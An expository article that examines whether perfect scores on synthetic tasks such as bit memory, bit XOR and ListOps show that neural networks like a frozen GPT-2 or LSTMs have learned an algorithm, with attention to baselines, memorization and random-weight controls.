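# Synthetic algorithmic tasks as tests of whether a neural network has learned an algorithm

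## The tasks and what it means to learn an algorithm

A synthetic algorithmic task is an exercise for a neural network in which a program generates the inputs and a short, exact procedure determines the correct output. Examples include copying a string of bits and adding two binary numbers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs on example inputs come close to the correct ones. Researchers have used such tasks since the 1990s, partly to compare network designs and partly to find out what kinds of computation a network can learn from examples alone.

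When a network answers every test case correctly, researchers often write that it has learned the algorithm. This is a claim about how the network gets its answers, but the score measures only whether they are correct.

### Functions, algorithms and lookup tables

The neuroscientist Marr (1982) used a supermarket cash register to explain the difference between a function and an algorithm. The register computes addition, a function that assigns one number to every pair of numbers, such as 7 to the pair (3, 4). The function is the same in Arabic, Roman and binary numerals, and it doesn't specify how to find the sum, whereas an algorithm does. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first, carry 1 whenever a column exceeds 9, and move one column to the left. Marr pointed out that one function usually has several algorithms, and that different algorithms tend to fail in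 very different ways at the limits of their performance. Two machines can therefore give the same answer to every sum tested and still use different algorithms.

Logicians have a stricter notion, the effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, it consists of a finite number of exact instructions that, carried out without error, produce the result in a finite number of steps. These instructions can cover infinitely many inputs.

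A lookup table stores one answer for each input. A table for adding any two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. A table for adding two 20-bit binary numbers needs 2^40, about 1.1 trillion, and has no entries for 21-bit numbers. The carrying method needs only the 100 sums of two decimal digits and one rule about carries, and it works for numbers of any length.

Many procedures lie between these two. An adding machine, for example, might decide whether a column receives a carry by inspecting only the three columns to its right. On random ten-digit numbers it would give a wrong sum roughly once in 300 cases, because a carry seldom travels further than that. It would fail on 9,999,999,999 + 1. Such a procedure is a shortcut, meaning that it gives right answers on most or all of the inputs that resemble the training examples, but not on all valid inputs.

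*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) addresses the objection that every neural network is already an algorithm, since its weights amount to a finite list of exact multiplications and additions. It separates programs that have a compressed description from programs that do not. On that view, a trained network "has" an algorithm when someone could describe its behavior far more briefly than by listing its weights. *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015) stressed a different property, the ability to handle inputs of any size. This property gives a more useful definition for judging experiments. A network has learned the algorithm if it computes the right output by a procedure that works for every valid input, including inputs longer than any in its training. In practice, "every valid input" means every input that fits in the machine's memory.

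### The tasks

Six tasks recur in this literature.

| Task | Input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0110, then an end marker | 0110 |
| Bit memory | 0110, 1011, 1100, then 1?1? | 1011 |
| Elementwise XOR | 01101 and 11001 | 10100 |
| Parity | 10110 | 1 |
| ListOps | [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0] | 4 |
| Binary addition | 1010 + 0111, lowest bit first | 11001 |

Copying requires only storage. The network receives the whole string before it can begin to answer, so it must store every bit. Bit memory also requires search. The network receives several strings, then a copy of one of them with about half its bits hidden. It must use the visible bits to identify the string and fill in the rest from memory. *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021) used five strings of 1,000 bits each and hid each bit of the copy with probability one half.

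Elementwise XOR compares two strings position by position and writes 1 where they differ. Parity is the task of determining whether the number of 1s in a single string is odd, which is the same as taking the XOR of all its bits. The two tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In elementwise XOR, each output bit depends on exactly two input bits, however long the strings are, and changing one input bit changes one output bit. Parity's single output depends on every input bit. Changing any one of them reverses the answer, and knowing all but one bit of a random string gives no better than a 50% chance of guessing it correctly. The natural procedure for parity is to read along the string and flip a one-bit tally at every 1, so the string 10110 gives the tallies 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

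A ListOps expression consists of nested lists, each with an operation such as MAX or MIN, and its value is a single digit. In the example, which comes from Lu and colleagues, the inner list has the value 2, and the largest of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 is 4. A procedure that skipped the inner list would also return 4. Skipping inner lists gives the right answer for many expressions, which matters when interpreting ListOps scores.

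Binary addition lies between elementwise XOR and parity. Most output bits depend on a few neighboring columns, but a long run of carries can make the last bit depend on the first column. The example adds 5 and 14 to get 19, with carries from the third and fourth columns. Kaiser and Sutskever noted that the layout of the input changes the problem. If the two bits of each column arrive together, a machine that remembers only the current carry can add the numbers. If one number follows the other, as in their experiments, the network must also find the matching bits.

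Networks are scored by per-bit accuracy, the share of output bits that are right, or by exact-match accuracy, the share of test cases in which the whole output is right. Kaiser and Sutskever reported exact-match accuracy. The two scores can differ widely. A network that gets each bit right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole 100-bit output right only 37 percent of the time. Either score should be compared with a baseline, the score a simple strategy reaches without the algorithm. For parity, random guessing scores 50 percent.

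### How recurrent networks and transformers process a sequence

Most of the experiments concern two network designs, both of which take their input as a sequence of tokens. A token is a unit of the input chosen by the researcher, such as a bit, a digit, a bracket or a block of 50 bits.

A recurrent network processes one token at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers of fixed size. At each token it computes a new state from the old state and the token, so the state must hold everything the network will need later about the earlier input. One bit is enough for parity, but copying requires storing the entire string, and a long enough string will not fit. Training is also difficult because the error signals that adjust the weights tend to shrink exponentially as they travel back through the time steps. To overcome this, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, designed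 the LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells that preserve their contents and gates that learn when to let information in and out.

A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps a separate list of numbers, a vector, for every token. It processes these vectors in a fixed number of layers. In each layer every position consults the earlier positions through an operation called attention. Leaving out some rescaling, the step is

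$$u_i = v_i + \sum_{j \le i} p_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $p_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to it. The weights for each position add up to 1, and a weight is large when the vector at $j$ matches what position $i$ is looking up. A small network then transforms each position's vector on its own, and the next layer repeats the process on the results. The version of the language model GPT-2 that Lu and colleagues mostly used has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

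Matching tokens by content alone does not reveal their order, so the model also needs information about their positions. Elementwise XOR, for example, pairs the third bit of one string with the third bit of the other, whatever their values. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and adds it to the embedding of the token there. The number of positions is limited, and the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once is called its context length.

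The two designs have opposite weaknesses. A recurrent network takes more computing steps as the input grows, but its memory stays the same size. A transformer's memory grows with the input, but its number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps can build on one another before it answers. The transformer's lookup is also imperfect. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) restates a known property of softmax, the standard formula for turning match scores into weights: each additional token takes some weight away from all the others. If the sought token has a match score of 5 and every other token has a score of 0, the sought token receives 94 percent of the weight among ten others, but only 13 percent among a thousand.

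### Why researchers generate their tasks

A generator can supply unlimited examples. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber generated most of their training sequences at random during training. This rules out memorizing whole cases when inputs are long, since there are 2^160 sequences of twenty 8-bit vectors. Short inputs could still be memorized, because there are only 1,024 ten-bit strings and a training run of ordinary length will contain all of them many times.

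Algorithmic tasks have exact answers, so nobody has to judge the quality of an output. Researchers can also set the difficulty with one number, such as the length of a string or the depth of its nesting. In *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024) proposed grading test problems by the computation they require, measured by the size and shape of the circuit that evaluates an algebraic expression.

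Another reason for using synthetic tasks has become more important with large language models. These models train on enormous amounts of web text, which may contain the questions and answers of any published test. A freshly generated string of random bits is not on the web, so fresh inputs guard against a model recalling the answer. The model may still recall a method such as carrying in addition, which is described on the web many times.

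### Where the tasks come from

In the 1990s the central problem for recurrent networks was the long time lag, in which hundreds of irrelevant inputs separate an early input from the answer it determines. Researchers invented tasks to isolate this problem. In the latch problem and the closely related 2-sequence problem, the first element of a sequence shows which of two classes the sequence belongs to, the rest is noise, and the network must name the class at the end. In the adding problem, each element is a number with a marker showing whether to add it, and the network must output the sum of the two numbers marked for adding. In the temporal order task, an X or a Y appears at each of two places in a string of 100 to 110 symbols, and the network must report whether the pair was XX, XY, YX or YY.

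The LSTM did well on the harder tasks. Hochreiter (1997) reported that on adding problems with sequences of at least 1,000 elements, it gave one wrong answer in 2,560 test sequences after training on 853,000 sequences. An answer counted as right if it fell within 0.04 of the target. The LSTM also made one mistake in 2,560 on the temporal order task.

Random guessing could solve the easier tasks. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew all the weights of a small network at random until one draw classified 100 training sequences correctly, then tested that network on 100 more. For parity on sequences of 500 to 600 elements, one of their networks needed 250 draws on average, and the result classified every test sequence correctly. Of six methods that other researchers had tried earlier, only one had reached zero error, after about 810,000 trials on sequences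 of just 25 to 50 elements. The guessed networks may well have computed parity properly, but the experiment undermined the use of the task as proof of a good training method, because solutions were so common among the possible weights that blind search found them. They added that other input formats or kinds of noise might make guessing less effective.

The copy task in its present form comes from Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*. They attached an external memory of 128 rows to a network and let it learn where to write and read. They trained this network, the Neural Turing Machine, and an LSTM without external memory to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random 8-bit vectors. The LSTM copied sequences of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but deteriorated rapidly beyond that length. The Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes.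 At length 120 it duplicated one vector, which pushed everything after it one step out of place.

Graves and colleagues concluded that the network had learned "some form of copy algorithm", based on its memory use as well as its scores. It wrote each vector to the next row of memory, went back to the first row, and read the rows out in order. The second task was to copy a sequence a given number of times. After training with up to ten repetitions, the network still copied fairly accurately beyond ten, but it did not stop after the right number because its counting had not generalized.

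### From a score to a claim

A perfect score might support any of several claims, some much stronger than others. The weakest is that the network is right on typical inputs from its training distribution, meaning the lengths and kinds of input its training examples came from. A stronger claim is that it is right on every input of those lengths, including rare and awkward ones. A still stronger one is that it stays right on longer inputs, which researchers call length generalization. The next is that it is right on all valid inputs, and the strongest adds that it does this by a procedure someone has identified.

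Testing alone cannot show that a network's procedure is correct on inputs of every size. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) proves that for any correct procedure of a certain type, and any size m, another procedure gives identical answers on every input up to size m and a wrong one on some input of size m + 1. The second procedure has m + 2 times as many internal states as the first, which let it keep count and emit a wrong symbol once the count reaches m + 1. The paper also proves that if only finitely many procedures are possible, there is some size such that any procedure correct up to that size is correct on every input within its range. A finite test is therefore stronger evidence when there is a limit on how complicated the network's procedure could be, although the size needed is usually unknown for a trained network.

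Lu and colleagues trained small parts of an otherwise frozen language model. It scored 100 percent on bit memory and elementwise XOR, which they took to mean that it could "recover the exact algorithm". Does a test like theirs support the claim that a model is right on typical inputs, or that it is right on all inputs by a known procedure?

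## Bit memory and bit XOR in a frozen language model

The claim that a perfect score means an exact algorithm comes from a study by Lu and colleagues, which tested whether a transformer trained on ordinary text could process images, proteins and bit strings with almost none of its weights changed. They called this ability "universal computation", meaning the ability to learn useful representations of many kinds of data. The phrase usually refers to the stronger ability to run any program.

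### What training could change

The frozen model was GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word of a text. Its attention layers and its feedforward layers, the small networks that follow each attention step, stayed fixed. Training on a new task could adjust only four parts: the input layer, which turns each token into a vector; the output layer, which turns the final vector into an answer; the vectors that mark positions; and the parameters of layer normalization. Layer normalization rescales the numbers in a vector to a common mean and spread, then multiplies each by a trained factor and adds a trained constant. GPT-2 does this twice in each of its 12 layers.

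For one of the image tasks, the trainable parts made up about 0.086 percent of the model's 124 million weights. Bit memory has wider tokens, and by the same count it has about 245,000 trainable weights, compared with about 85 million in the frozen layers.

The input layer, the output layer and layer normalization each act on one token at a time. Only attention moves information between tokens, and its weight matrices were frozen after language training. Lu and colleagues concluded that the frozen layers perform almost all of the computation. But training on the bit tasks still changes the vectors that the attention matrices receive. Attention gives weight to tokens whose vectors match, so a new input layer and new position vectors can produce a new attention pattern from the same matrices.

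A later theoretical paper, *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026), studies the extreme case of a transformer with unchanging weights that can imitate other transformers when given an input embedding layer that describes them. The input layer acts as a program that the frozen weights run. A frozen model's perfect score therefore does not show how much of the algorithm the language model already contained and how much the trained parts supplied.

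For bit memory, Lu and colleagues cut the five strings of 1,000 bits and the partly hidden copy into chunks of 50 bits, one per token, giving 100 tokens for the stored strings and 20 for the copy. They code the bits as +1 and −1, and hidden bits as 0. At each of the last 20 tokens, the network must output the 50 bits of that token's chunk. In bit XOR, the network receives two strings of five bits, one bit per token, and answers at the five tokens of the second string.

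### The scores

Lu and colleagues compared the frozen language model with several alternatives, including networks that had never seen any language.

| Network | Main layers | Bit memory | Bit XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained on language | frozen | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 design, all weights trained on the task | trained | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 design, pretrained on bit memory | frozen | 100% | 100% |
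| Vision transformer, pretrained on images | frozen | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 design, random weights with GPT-2's statistics | frozen | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 design, default random weights | frozen | 75.8% | 100% |
| LSTM, 3 layers | trained | 60.9% | 50.1% |
| LSTM, 3 layers, random weights | frozen | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| LSTM, 12 layers with additions, random weights | frozen | 75.0% | 50.0% |

The study also covered ListOps, handwritten digits, two versions of an image classification task and protein folding. The frozen language model reached 98.0 percent on the digits and 38.4 percent on ListOps, but the claim of an exact algorithm is based only on the two bit tasks.

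For the row labelled "GPT-2's statistics", Lu and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights in each layer with random weights that had the same mean and standard deviation. This removed the specific connections GPT-2 had learned from text, yet both bit scores stayed at 100 percent, so whatever GPT-2 had learned about language was unnecessary for bit memory and bit XOR. Lu and colleagues concluded that better initialization could not replace language pretraining, but their evidence came from other tasks, chiefly an image task where the score fell from 68.2 to 56.5 percent.

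Pretraining did speed up training on XOR, where the frozen language model needed about 40 times fewer steps than the one with default random initialization. The abstract of the conference version, *Frozen Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Grover and colleagues, 2022), still presents strong results on non-language tasks as the main finding.

### The origin of bit memory

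Lu and colleagues adapted the task from Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*. Their subject was a recurrent network whose connections change while it runs. In an ordinary network the weights stay fixed after training, so everything it knows about the current input must sit in the activity of its neurons. They gave each connection a second, changeable part:

$$x_j(t)=\tanh\Big(\sum_i \big[w_{ij}+\alpha_{ij}H_{ij}(t)\big]\,x_i(t-1)\Big)$$

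$$H_{ij}(t+1)=\eta\,x_i(t-1)\,x_j(t)+(1-\eta)\,H_{ij}(t)$$

Here $x_j$ is the activity of neuron $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the fixed weight of the connection from neuron $i$, and $H_{ij}$ is a running average of the product of the two neurons' activities. $H_{ij}$ starts at zero in every episode and then changes by itself. Training sets $w$, the rate $\eta$, and the coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$, which determines how far each connection can change.

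This rule suits the task well because it strengthens the connection between two neurons that are both at +1 while a string is shown. When half of the string is shown again later, the visible bits push the hidden ones toward their stored values. Hopfield showed in 1982 that hand-designed networks of this type can restore damaged patterns, so the experiment tested whether training alone could find such a design.

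The network had 1,001 neurons, one for each bit and one with a constant output. It received five strings of 1,000 bits for ten time steps each, and went through the whole set three times in random order. It then received one of the strings again with half of its bits set to zero. In all ten runs, the share of wrong bits fell below 1 percent within about 200 episodes.

An ordinary recurrent network and an LSTM both failed on the full task, despite much experimentation. Miconi and colleagues then reduced the problem to two strings of 50 bits and enlarged the networks to 2,050 neurons. The LSTM solved this version imperfectly after about 500,000 episodes. A plastic network with 51 neurons got below 1 percent error within 2,000 episodes.

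In the transformer version of the task, all 100 stored chunks remain available in full until the end, so the network only has to find the right one. The three-layer LSTM must store 5,000 random bits in a state of about 4,600 numbers (768 cells and 768 outputs in each layer), or more than one bit per number, before it knows which string it will need. Comparing the two designs on bit memory therefore mostly measures how much storage each provides, and the transformer's perfect score is evidence that it can find the right chunk.

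### What copying the visible bits scores

Lu and colleagues gave no baseline score for bit memory. Their released code, *universal-computation* (2021), contains enough to calculate one. Its scoring function compares the network's output with the original string at all 1,000 positions, including the 500 or so that the network can see. A network that copies the visible bits and guesses the hidden ones therefore scores

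$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=75\%$$

without remembering anything about the five strings. The frozen transformer with default random weights scored 75.8 percent and the improved frozen LSTM 75.0. Lu and colleagues described the accuracies of random transformers as "surprisingly strong", but on bit memory the score is almost exactly what copying gives.

If a network copies every visible bit correctly and gets a share $h$ of the hidden ones right, its score is $S=\tfrac12+\tfrac12h$, so $h=2S-1$. A score of 75.8 percent then means 51.6 percent of the hidden bits, barely better than a coin. The same conversion helps with an experiment in which Lu and colleagues trained only some of the four adjustable parts:

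| Parts trained | Pretrained GPT-2 | Hidden bits right | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 76% | 52% | 75% |
| Output and layer normalization | 94% | 88% | 75% |
| Output and input layer | 98% | 96% | 75% |
| All four | 100% | 100% | 76% |

With pretrained weights, training either the input layer or layer normalization alone is enough to achieve most of the retrieval, but no combination of trained parts achieved any with default random weights.

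The fully trained LSTM scored 60.9 percent, which is below the copying baseline, so it did not even copy reliably. Copying is harder for it than for the other networks because it has no residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so carry the visible bits past each layer. The improved LSTM in the last row of the first table has these connections, along with position vectors, and its score matches the copying baseline to one decimal place.

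The same caution applies to the original experiment, where Miconi and colleagues fixed the neurons of the visible bits at their correct values and counted errors over the whole string. Guessing the hidden bits would therefore have given an error of 25 percent, and an error just under 1 percent can mean that nearly 2 percent of the hidden bits are wrong.

Averaging over bits also means that a reported 100 percent may include errors. By default the code tests on 25 batches of four strings, or 100,000 bits. A score of 99.95 percent would round to 100.0 but leave an average of half a wrong bit per string. If such errors were independent, about four strings in ten would contain at least one. Even if all 100 strings were correct, the true failure rate could still be a few percent per string.

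### One lookup solves bit memory

A transformer's central operation, attention, is almost exactly the procedure that bit memory requires. In the example from the table of tasks, the stored strings are 0110, 1011 and 1100, and the query is 1?1?, which becomes (+1, 0, +1, 0) in the +1/−1 code. The dot product of the query and a stored string, found by multiplying them position by position and adding the results, measures how well the two agree. It is 1 + 1 = 2 for 1011, −1 + 1 = 0 for 0110, and 1 − 1 = 0 for 1100. Since 1011 has the highest dot product, its second and fourth bits fill the gaps.

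The matching chunk stands out much more when chunks are 50 bits long. About 25 bits of the query chunk are visible, and each adds 1 to the dot product with the matching chunk, for a total of about 25. An unrelated random chunk agrees with each visible bit half the time, so its dot product averages 0, with a standard deviation of √25 = 5. The best of the 99 wrong chunks will usually reach 12 or 13. Softmax turns a lead of 12 into a weight about 160,000 times as large, so the query position takes practically everything from the right chunk. The residual connection keeps the bits that were already visible, and the output layer reads off all 50, so one of GPT-2's 12 attention layers is enough.

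In the real network the match scores also pass through GPT-2's frozen matrices, and GPT-2 divides them by 8. The trained parts must keep the right match distinct after these steps. This may explain why the spread of the random weights mattered so much. GPT-2's default random weights have a standard deviation of only 0.02, which makes match scores small and attention nearly even across tokens. Random weights drawn with the statistics of the trained network could produce larger scores. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

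Their first-layer attention maps, which show how much weight each position gives to every other position, fit the lookup account. On bit memory, the tokens of the partly hidden string attend to the correct stored string, and the choice depends on how similar the contents are, not only on position.

The frozen GPT-2 probably retrieves the right string by comparing contents. Whether it recovered "the exact algorithm" is less clear, because at least two procedures fit the scores. One compares the whole query with each whole string and picks the best match. The other handles each chunk of the query separately and copies the stored chunk that matches it best.

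The chunk-by-chunk procedure can go wrong when a wrong chunk agrees with every visible bit and so ties with the correct one. At each of the 50 positions, a random wrong chunk has a 3/4 chance of passing, because the bit is either hidden or happens to agree. The probability of passing at all 50 is (3/4)^50, about 1 in 1.8 million. With 20 query chunks and 99 wrong candidates for each, a tie occurs in about one test case in 900. A tie produces about eight wrong bits on average, or one in 100,000 over the whole test, so this procedure's score also rounds to 100 percent. Comparing whole strings would practically never produce a tie, since the corresponding probability is (3/4)^1000.

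The two procedures perform very differently when stored strings are similar. Suppose that one stored string is a copy of another with a single bit changed in each of its 20 chunks. On average, the changed bit is hidden in half of the query's chunks, so those chunks match both strings. The chunk-by-chunk procedure has to guess there, and it gets the whole string right less than once in 300 attempts. The other procedure almost never fails, because it can use the ten or so changed bits that remain visible. Lu and colleagues tested only random strings, which hardly ever resemble each other.

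### Bit XOR has 1,024 inputs

Elementwise XOR also takes few steps. Attention can use the position vectors to match each token of the second string with its partner in the first, which is always five places back. The position then holds the sum of the two bits, which is 0, 1 or 2, and the correct output is 1 only when the sum is 1. No single threshold separates 1 from both 0 and 2, so a weighted sum alone cannot give the answer, but the feedforward layers can compute it because they apply a nonlinear function to their input.

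The first-layer attention maps show this pairing. In the frozen GPT-2, each answering position attends to the two bits it has to combine, which produces two diagonal lines on the map. The map for the random frozen transformer, which Lu and colleagues added in a June 2021 revision, has the same diagonals, but they are fainter, with more weight scattered between them. The maps support the view that the networks combine the correct pair of bits, but they cover only the first of 12 layers and do not show how later layers use its output. Lu and colleagues found no easily interpretable patterns on their other tasks.

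The XOR score is weaker evidence of a learned algorithm than the bit memory score, because nearly every XOR test case repeats a training case. In *universal-computation*, one function generates both the training and the test examples for the bit tasks and ignores the setting meant to distinguish them. An XOR input is two strings of five bits, so only 2^10 = 1,024 different inputs are possible. In bit memory, the five strings alone can take 2^5000 forms, so no test case will ever repeat a training case.

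The example notebook that comes with the code shows how quickly this happens. It trains the frozen GPT-2 on one random pair of strings at a time and stops when the average accuracy over the last 50 pairs reaches 99 percent. In the saved run, accuracy stayed between 60 and 76 percent for the first 4,500 pairs, then climbed, and training ended between pair 6,500 and pair 7,000. After 6,500 random draws from 1,024 inputs, the expected number of inputs not yet drawn is

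$$1024\left(\tfrac{1023}{1024}\right)^{6500}\approx 1.8$$

By the time the network performed well, it had been trained on nearly every possible input, most of them several times. The notebook's final figure, 248 correct bits out of 250, was also measured on the training examples.

A lookup table with 1,024 entries of five bits each, or 5,120 bits in total, would score 100 percent on this test. The model has nearly 50,000 trainable parameters on this task, so its size does not rule out memorization.

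The attention maps are one reason to doubt that the network stored a table. Another is that Lu and colleagues say the method still worked on strings of more than 256 bits, for which a table would be too large to store, though they gave no scores. The code fixes a single length for each training run, so their claim applies to networks trained and tested on strings of the same length. The study gives no evidence on whether the network trained on five-bit strings could handle six bits.

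### The LSTM's chance score

The LSTM got 50.1 percent on XOR even with all its weights trained. Lu and colleagues presented the comparison as a sign that the transformer design suits such problems well. Lack of capacity cannot explain the LSTM's low score, because an LSTM could solve the task by storing only the last five bits. At every step it would output the XOR of the incoming bit and the oldest stored bit, then replace the oldest bit with the new one. The network in the experiment had 768 memory cells in each of its three layers. The LSTM that Graves, Wayne and Danihelka trained to copy sequences held up to 160 random bits almost perfectly.

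The failure must lie in training, and the probable cause is that each output bit of XOR is statistically independent of each input bit taken alone. Knowing the third bit of only one of the strings, for example, does not help predict the third bit of the answer. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, and no step reduces the error until the network uses both bits together. An LSTM has to learn to store a bit for five steps before storing it can reduce the error. In a transformer, attention brings both bits to the same position from the start, even if only weakly.

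The training settings may also have contributed to the LSTMs' chance-level scores. Lu and colleagues trained the LSTMs with a lower learning rate than the transformers and reported no search for better settings on the bit tasks. A score at chance shows that this network did not find a solution with this training, but it is weak evidence about what an LSTM can compute.

### Success with random weights

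The random frozen transformer's perfect XOR score raises the question of how much a transformer can do without training its main layers. Zhong and Andreas (2024) studied this in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They built two-layer transformers with vectors of 1,024 numbers, set all the weights at random, and trained only the embeddings (the vectors for input tokens, positions and output tokens). They ran the experiment ten times for each task and reported the median.

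These networks scored 100 percent on four tasks: adding two numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, deciding whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced, and a lookup task called "needle in a haystack". In the lookup task, the input lists up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then repeats one marker, and the network must give its value. A fully trained LSTM scored only 53.0 percent on the ten-digit sums.

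Like bit XOR, the remainder task has few enough possible inputs to memorize (199² = 39,601), but Zhong and Andreas kept 5 percent of them out of training. The random transformer got all of these unseen sums right. When they trained only the output embeddings, accuracy was 47.9 percent on the training sums and 0.4 percent on the unseen ones, about what guessing gives. That network had memorized many answers without learning to add. The bit XOR test kept no inputs out of training, so a network that had memorized all the answers would have passed.

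Random transformers are poor at storing answers. Zhong and Andreas trained networks to memorize a table of 262,144 random associations. Fully trained networks learned 80.5 percent of it, or 2.9 bits per trainable weight, while those with only their embeddings trained learned 4.5 percent, or 0.4 bits per trainable weight. The success of random transformers on the four tasks therefore probably has little to do with lookup tables. Zhong and Andreas attribute this success to "subspace selection", meaning that training finds embeddings that confine the network's vectors to a few of the 1,024 available directions, in which the random weights already perform the required computation. If so, random transformers should fail when a task needs many directions at once. When Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of random transformers to imitate small target networks, the error rose sharply as the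 target's vectors grew from 12 numbers to 16 and then to 32.

This may also explain why the default random transformer found a marker among 30 but could not find a chunk in bit memory. A marker is one of a small set of symbols, and training can choose a convenient vector for each. A chunk of 50 random bits has 2^50 possible values and needs at least 50 independent directions to represent them, more than the random networks could handle in the imitation experiment. The two studies also differ in network depth, batch size and the form of the input, so this explanation is a conjecture.

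Zhong and Andreas checked how hard their tasks were by replacing attention with a running sum over the tokens. The modified network scored 17.7 percent on the lookup task and 26.4 percent on the sums, but 97.3 percent on the parentheses, so a network can reach the high nineties on that task without real attention.

Recurrent networks raised the same worry in the 1990s, when networks with randomly drawn weights solved parity. *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms* (Schmidhuber and Hochreiter, 1996), a technical note, first reported this. *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing* (Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio, 1999) gave a fuller account. Bengio had helped introduce several of the tasks in question.

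Guessing the network's parameters at random solved one version of the latch problem after six draws on average, against 1,600 trials for earlier methods. The network had only three parameters, and choosing the right combination of signs, out of eight, was almost enough to solve the problem. In another test, the network had to recognize strings that follow one of the small artificial grammars devised by the computer scientist Tomita. For the easiest of these grammars, guessing took 182 draws, while two other researchers had reported needing at least 23,000 training sequences.

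The guessed networks did not get these results by answering at random. A network that did so would classify all 100 training sequences correctly with a probability of 2^−100. The guessed networks also classified at least 99 percent of the separate test sequences correctly.

Small changes to a task could end the advantage of guessing. Parity took 2,906 draws with clean inputs on one network design, and 41,400 after Schmidhuber and colleagues added a little noise to each bit. The 2-sequence problem took 718 draws when only the first element of a sequence carried information, and about 68,000 when the first three did. They recommended guessing as a routine first test of any new benchmark, but added that a task that is easy to guess on one network design may still be a useful test for another.

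A transformer with random main layers solves bit XOR once its output layer and layer normalization are trained, so a perfect score on the task is little evidence of what GPT-2 learned from language. The LSTMs never did better than chance on it.

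## ListOps: nested expressions and imperfect scores

The frozen GPT-2 that scored 100 percent on both bit tasks scored only 38.4 percent on ListOps. Bit memory takes one lookup, and bit XOR takes one pairing of bits. A nested expression takes a chain of steps, because the inner lists must be evaluated before the lists that contain them. Published ListOps scores range from about 16 percent to 100 percent. These scores come from different networks and different versions of the task, and in one case the input was probably damaged.

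### A test of parsing

Nangia and Bowman (2018) designed ListOps to test whether latent tree models can learn to parse, which means finding the tree of nested phrases that linguists use to describe a sentence. These networks choose their own tree for each sentence and are trained on correct final answers without being shown correct trees. They did well on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. But their trees matched no recognizable grammar and changed from one training run to the next. This left it unclear whether the models could not learn to parse or natural language inference did not require it.

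ListOps tests parsing with nested expressions that use four operations on single digits: MAX, MIN, MED (the median) and SM (the sum modulo 10). Nangia and Bowman generated 90,000 training and 10,000 test examples with a short program and balanced the ten possible answers, so guessing scores 10 percent. The output is a single digit, so per-token accuracy and exact-match accuracy are the same.

The average tree depth in this dataset is 9.6, which is the depth of a token in its tree, averaged over tokens and expressions. Nangia and Bowman's trees join two parts at a time and add the elements of a list one by one, so even the flat list [MAX 2 9 4 0 ] has five levels. An average depth of 9.6 therefore does not mean nine or ten nested lists.

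### Evaluating an expression from left to right

The natural way to evaluate an expression in one pass is to keep a running value for each list that is still open. The steps for [SM 3 [MAX 2 [MIN 8 6 ] 4 ] 5 ] are as follows.

| Tokens read | Open lists and their running values |
|---|---|
| [SM 3 | SM: 3 |
| [MAX 2 | SM: 3, MAX: 2 |
| [MIN 8 6 | SM: 3, MAX: 2, MIN: 6 |
| ] | SM: 3, MAX: 6 |
| 4 | SM: 3, MAX: 6 |
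| ] | SM: 9 |
| 5 ] | answer: 4 |

When the innermost list closes, its value, 6, becomes an argument of the MAX list, and so on outwards. The last step adds 5 and 9 to get 14, then keeps the final digit, 4.

The memory this takes grows with the number of open lists. For MAX, MIN and SM, the procedure stores one digit and the name of the operation, about five bits per list. A median takes more because the procedure has to keep all the earlier digits. If a list has at most five arguments, there are 1,001 possible collections of up to four earlier digits, so storing one takes about ten bits. Nangia and Bowman argued that a recurrent network with a fixed-size state must therefore fail once the nesting is deep enough. A network that follows the tree avoids the problem because it handles only one partly finished list at each node.

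The argument is right for unlimited depth, but it probably doesn't explain Nangia and Bowman's scores. Storing ten open medians takes only about 100 bits. Enlarging the LSTM from 128 to 1,024 numbers per vector raised its score only from 73.3 to 74.4 percent, and the gain should have been much larger if the model had been short of memory. As with bit XOR, the difficulty was more likely in learning the procedure through training.

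### Good at inference, poor at parsing

Nangia and Bowman compared the LSTM with a TreeLSTM, which applies an LSTM-like step at each node of a tree and receives the correct tree with each expression. They also trained two latent tree models. RL-SPINN learns its parsing decisions by trial and error, and ST-Gumbel repeatedly chooses which parts to join, using an approximation that lets ordinary training adjust those choices. The right-hand column below shows earlier results on a language inference dataset.

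| Network | Tree | ListOps, best score | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 74.4% | 80.2–81.5% |
| TreeLSTM | supplied | 98.7% | 80.9% |
| RL-SPINN | chosen by the model | 64.8% | 83.3% |
| ST-Gumbel | chosen by the model | 61.0% | 84.6% |

The latent tree models beat the network with conventional parse trees on language inference. In the best runs on ListOps, they scored more than 30 points below that network and also below the LSTM, which uses no tree. Average accuracy over four training runs was 71.5 percent for the LSTM, 60.7 for RL-SPINN and 57.6 for ST-Gumbel.

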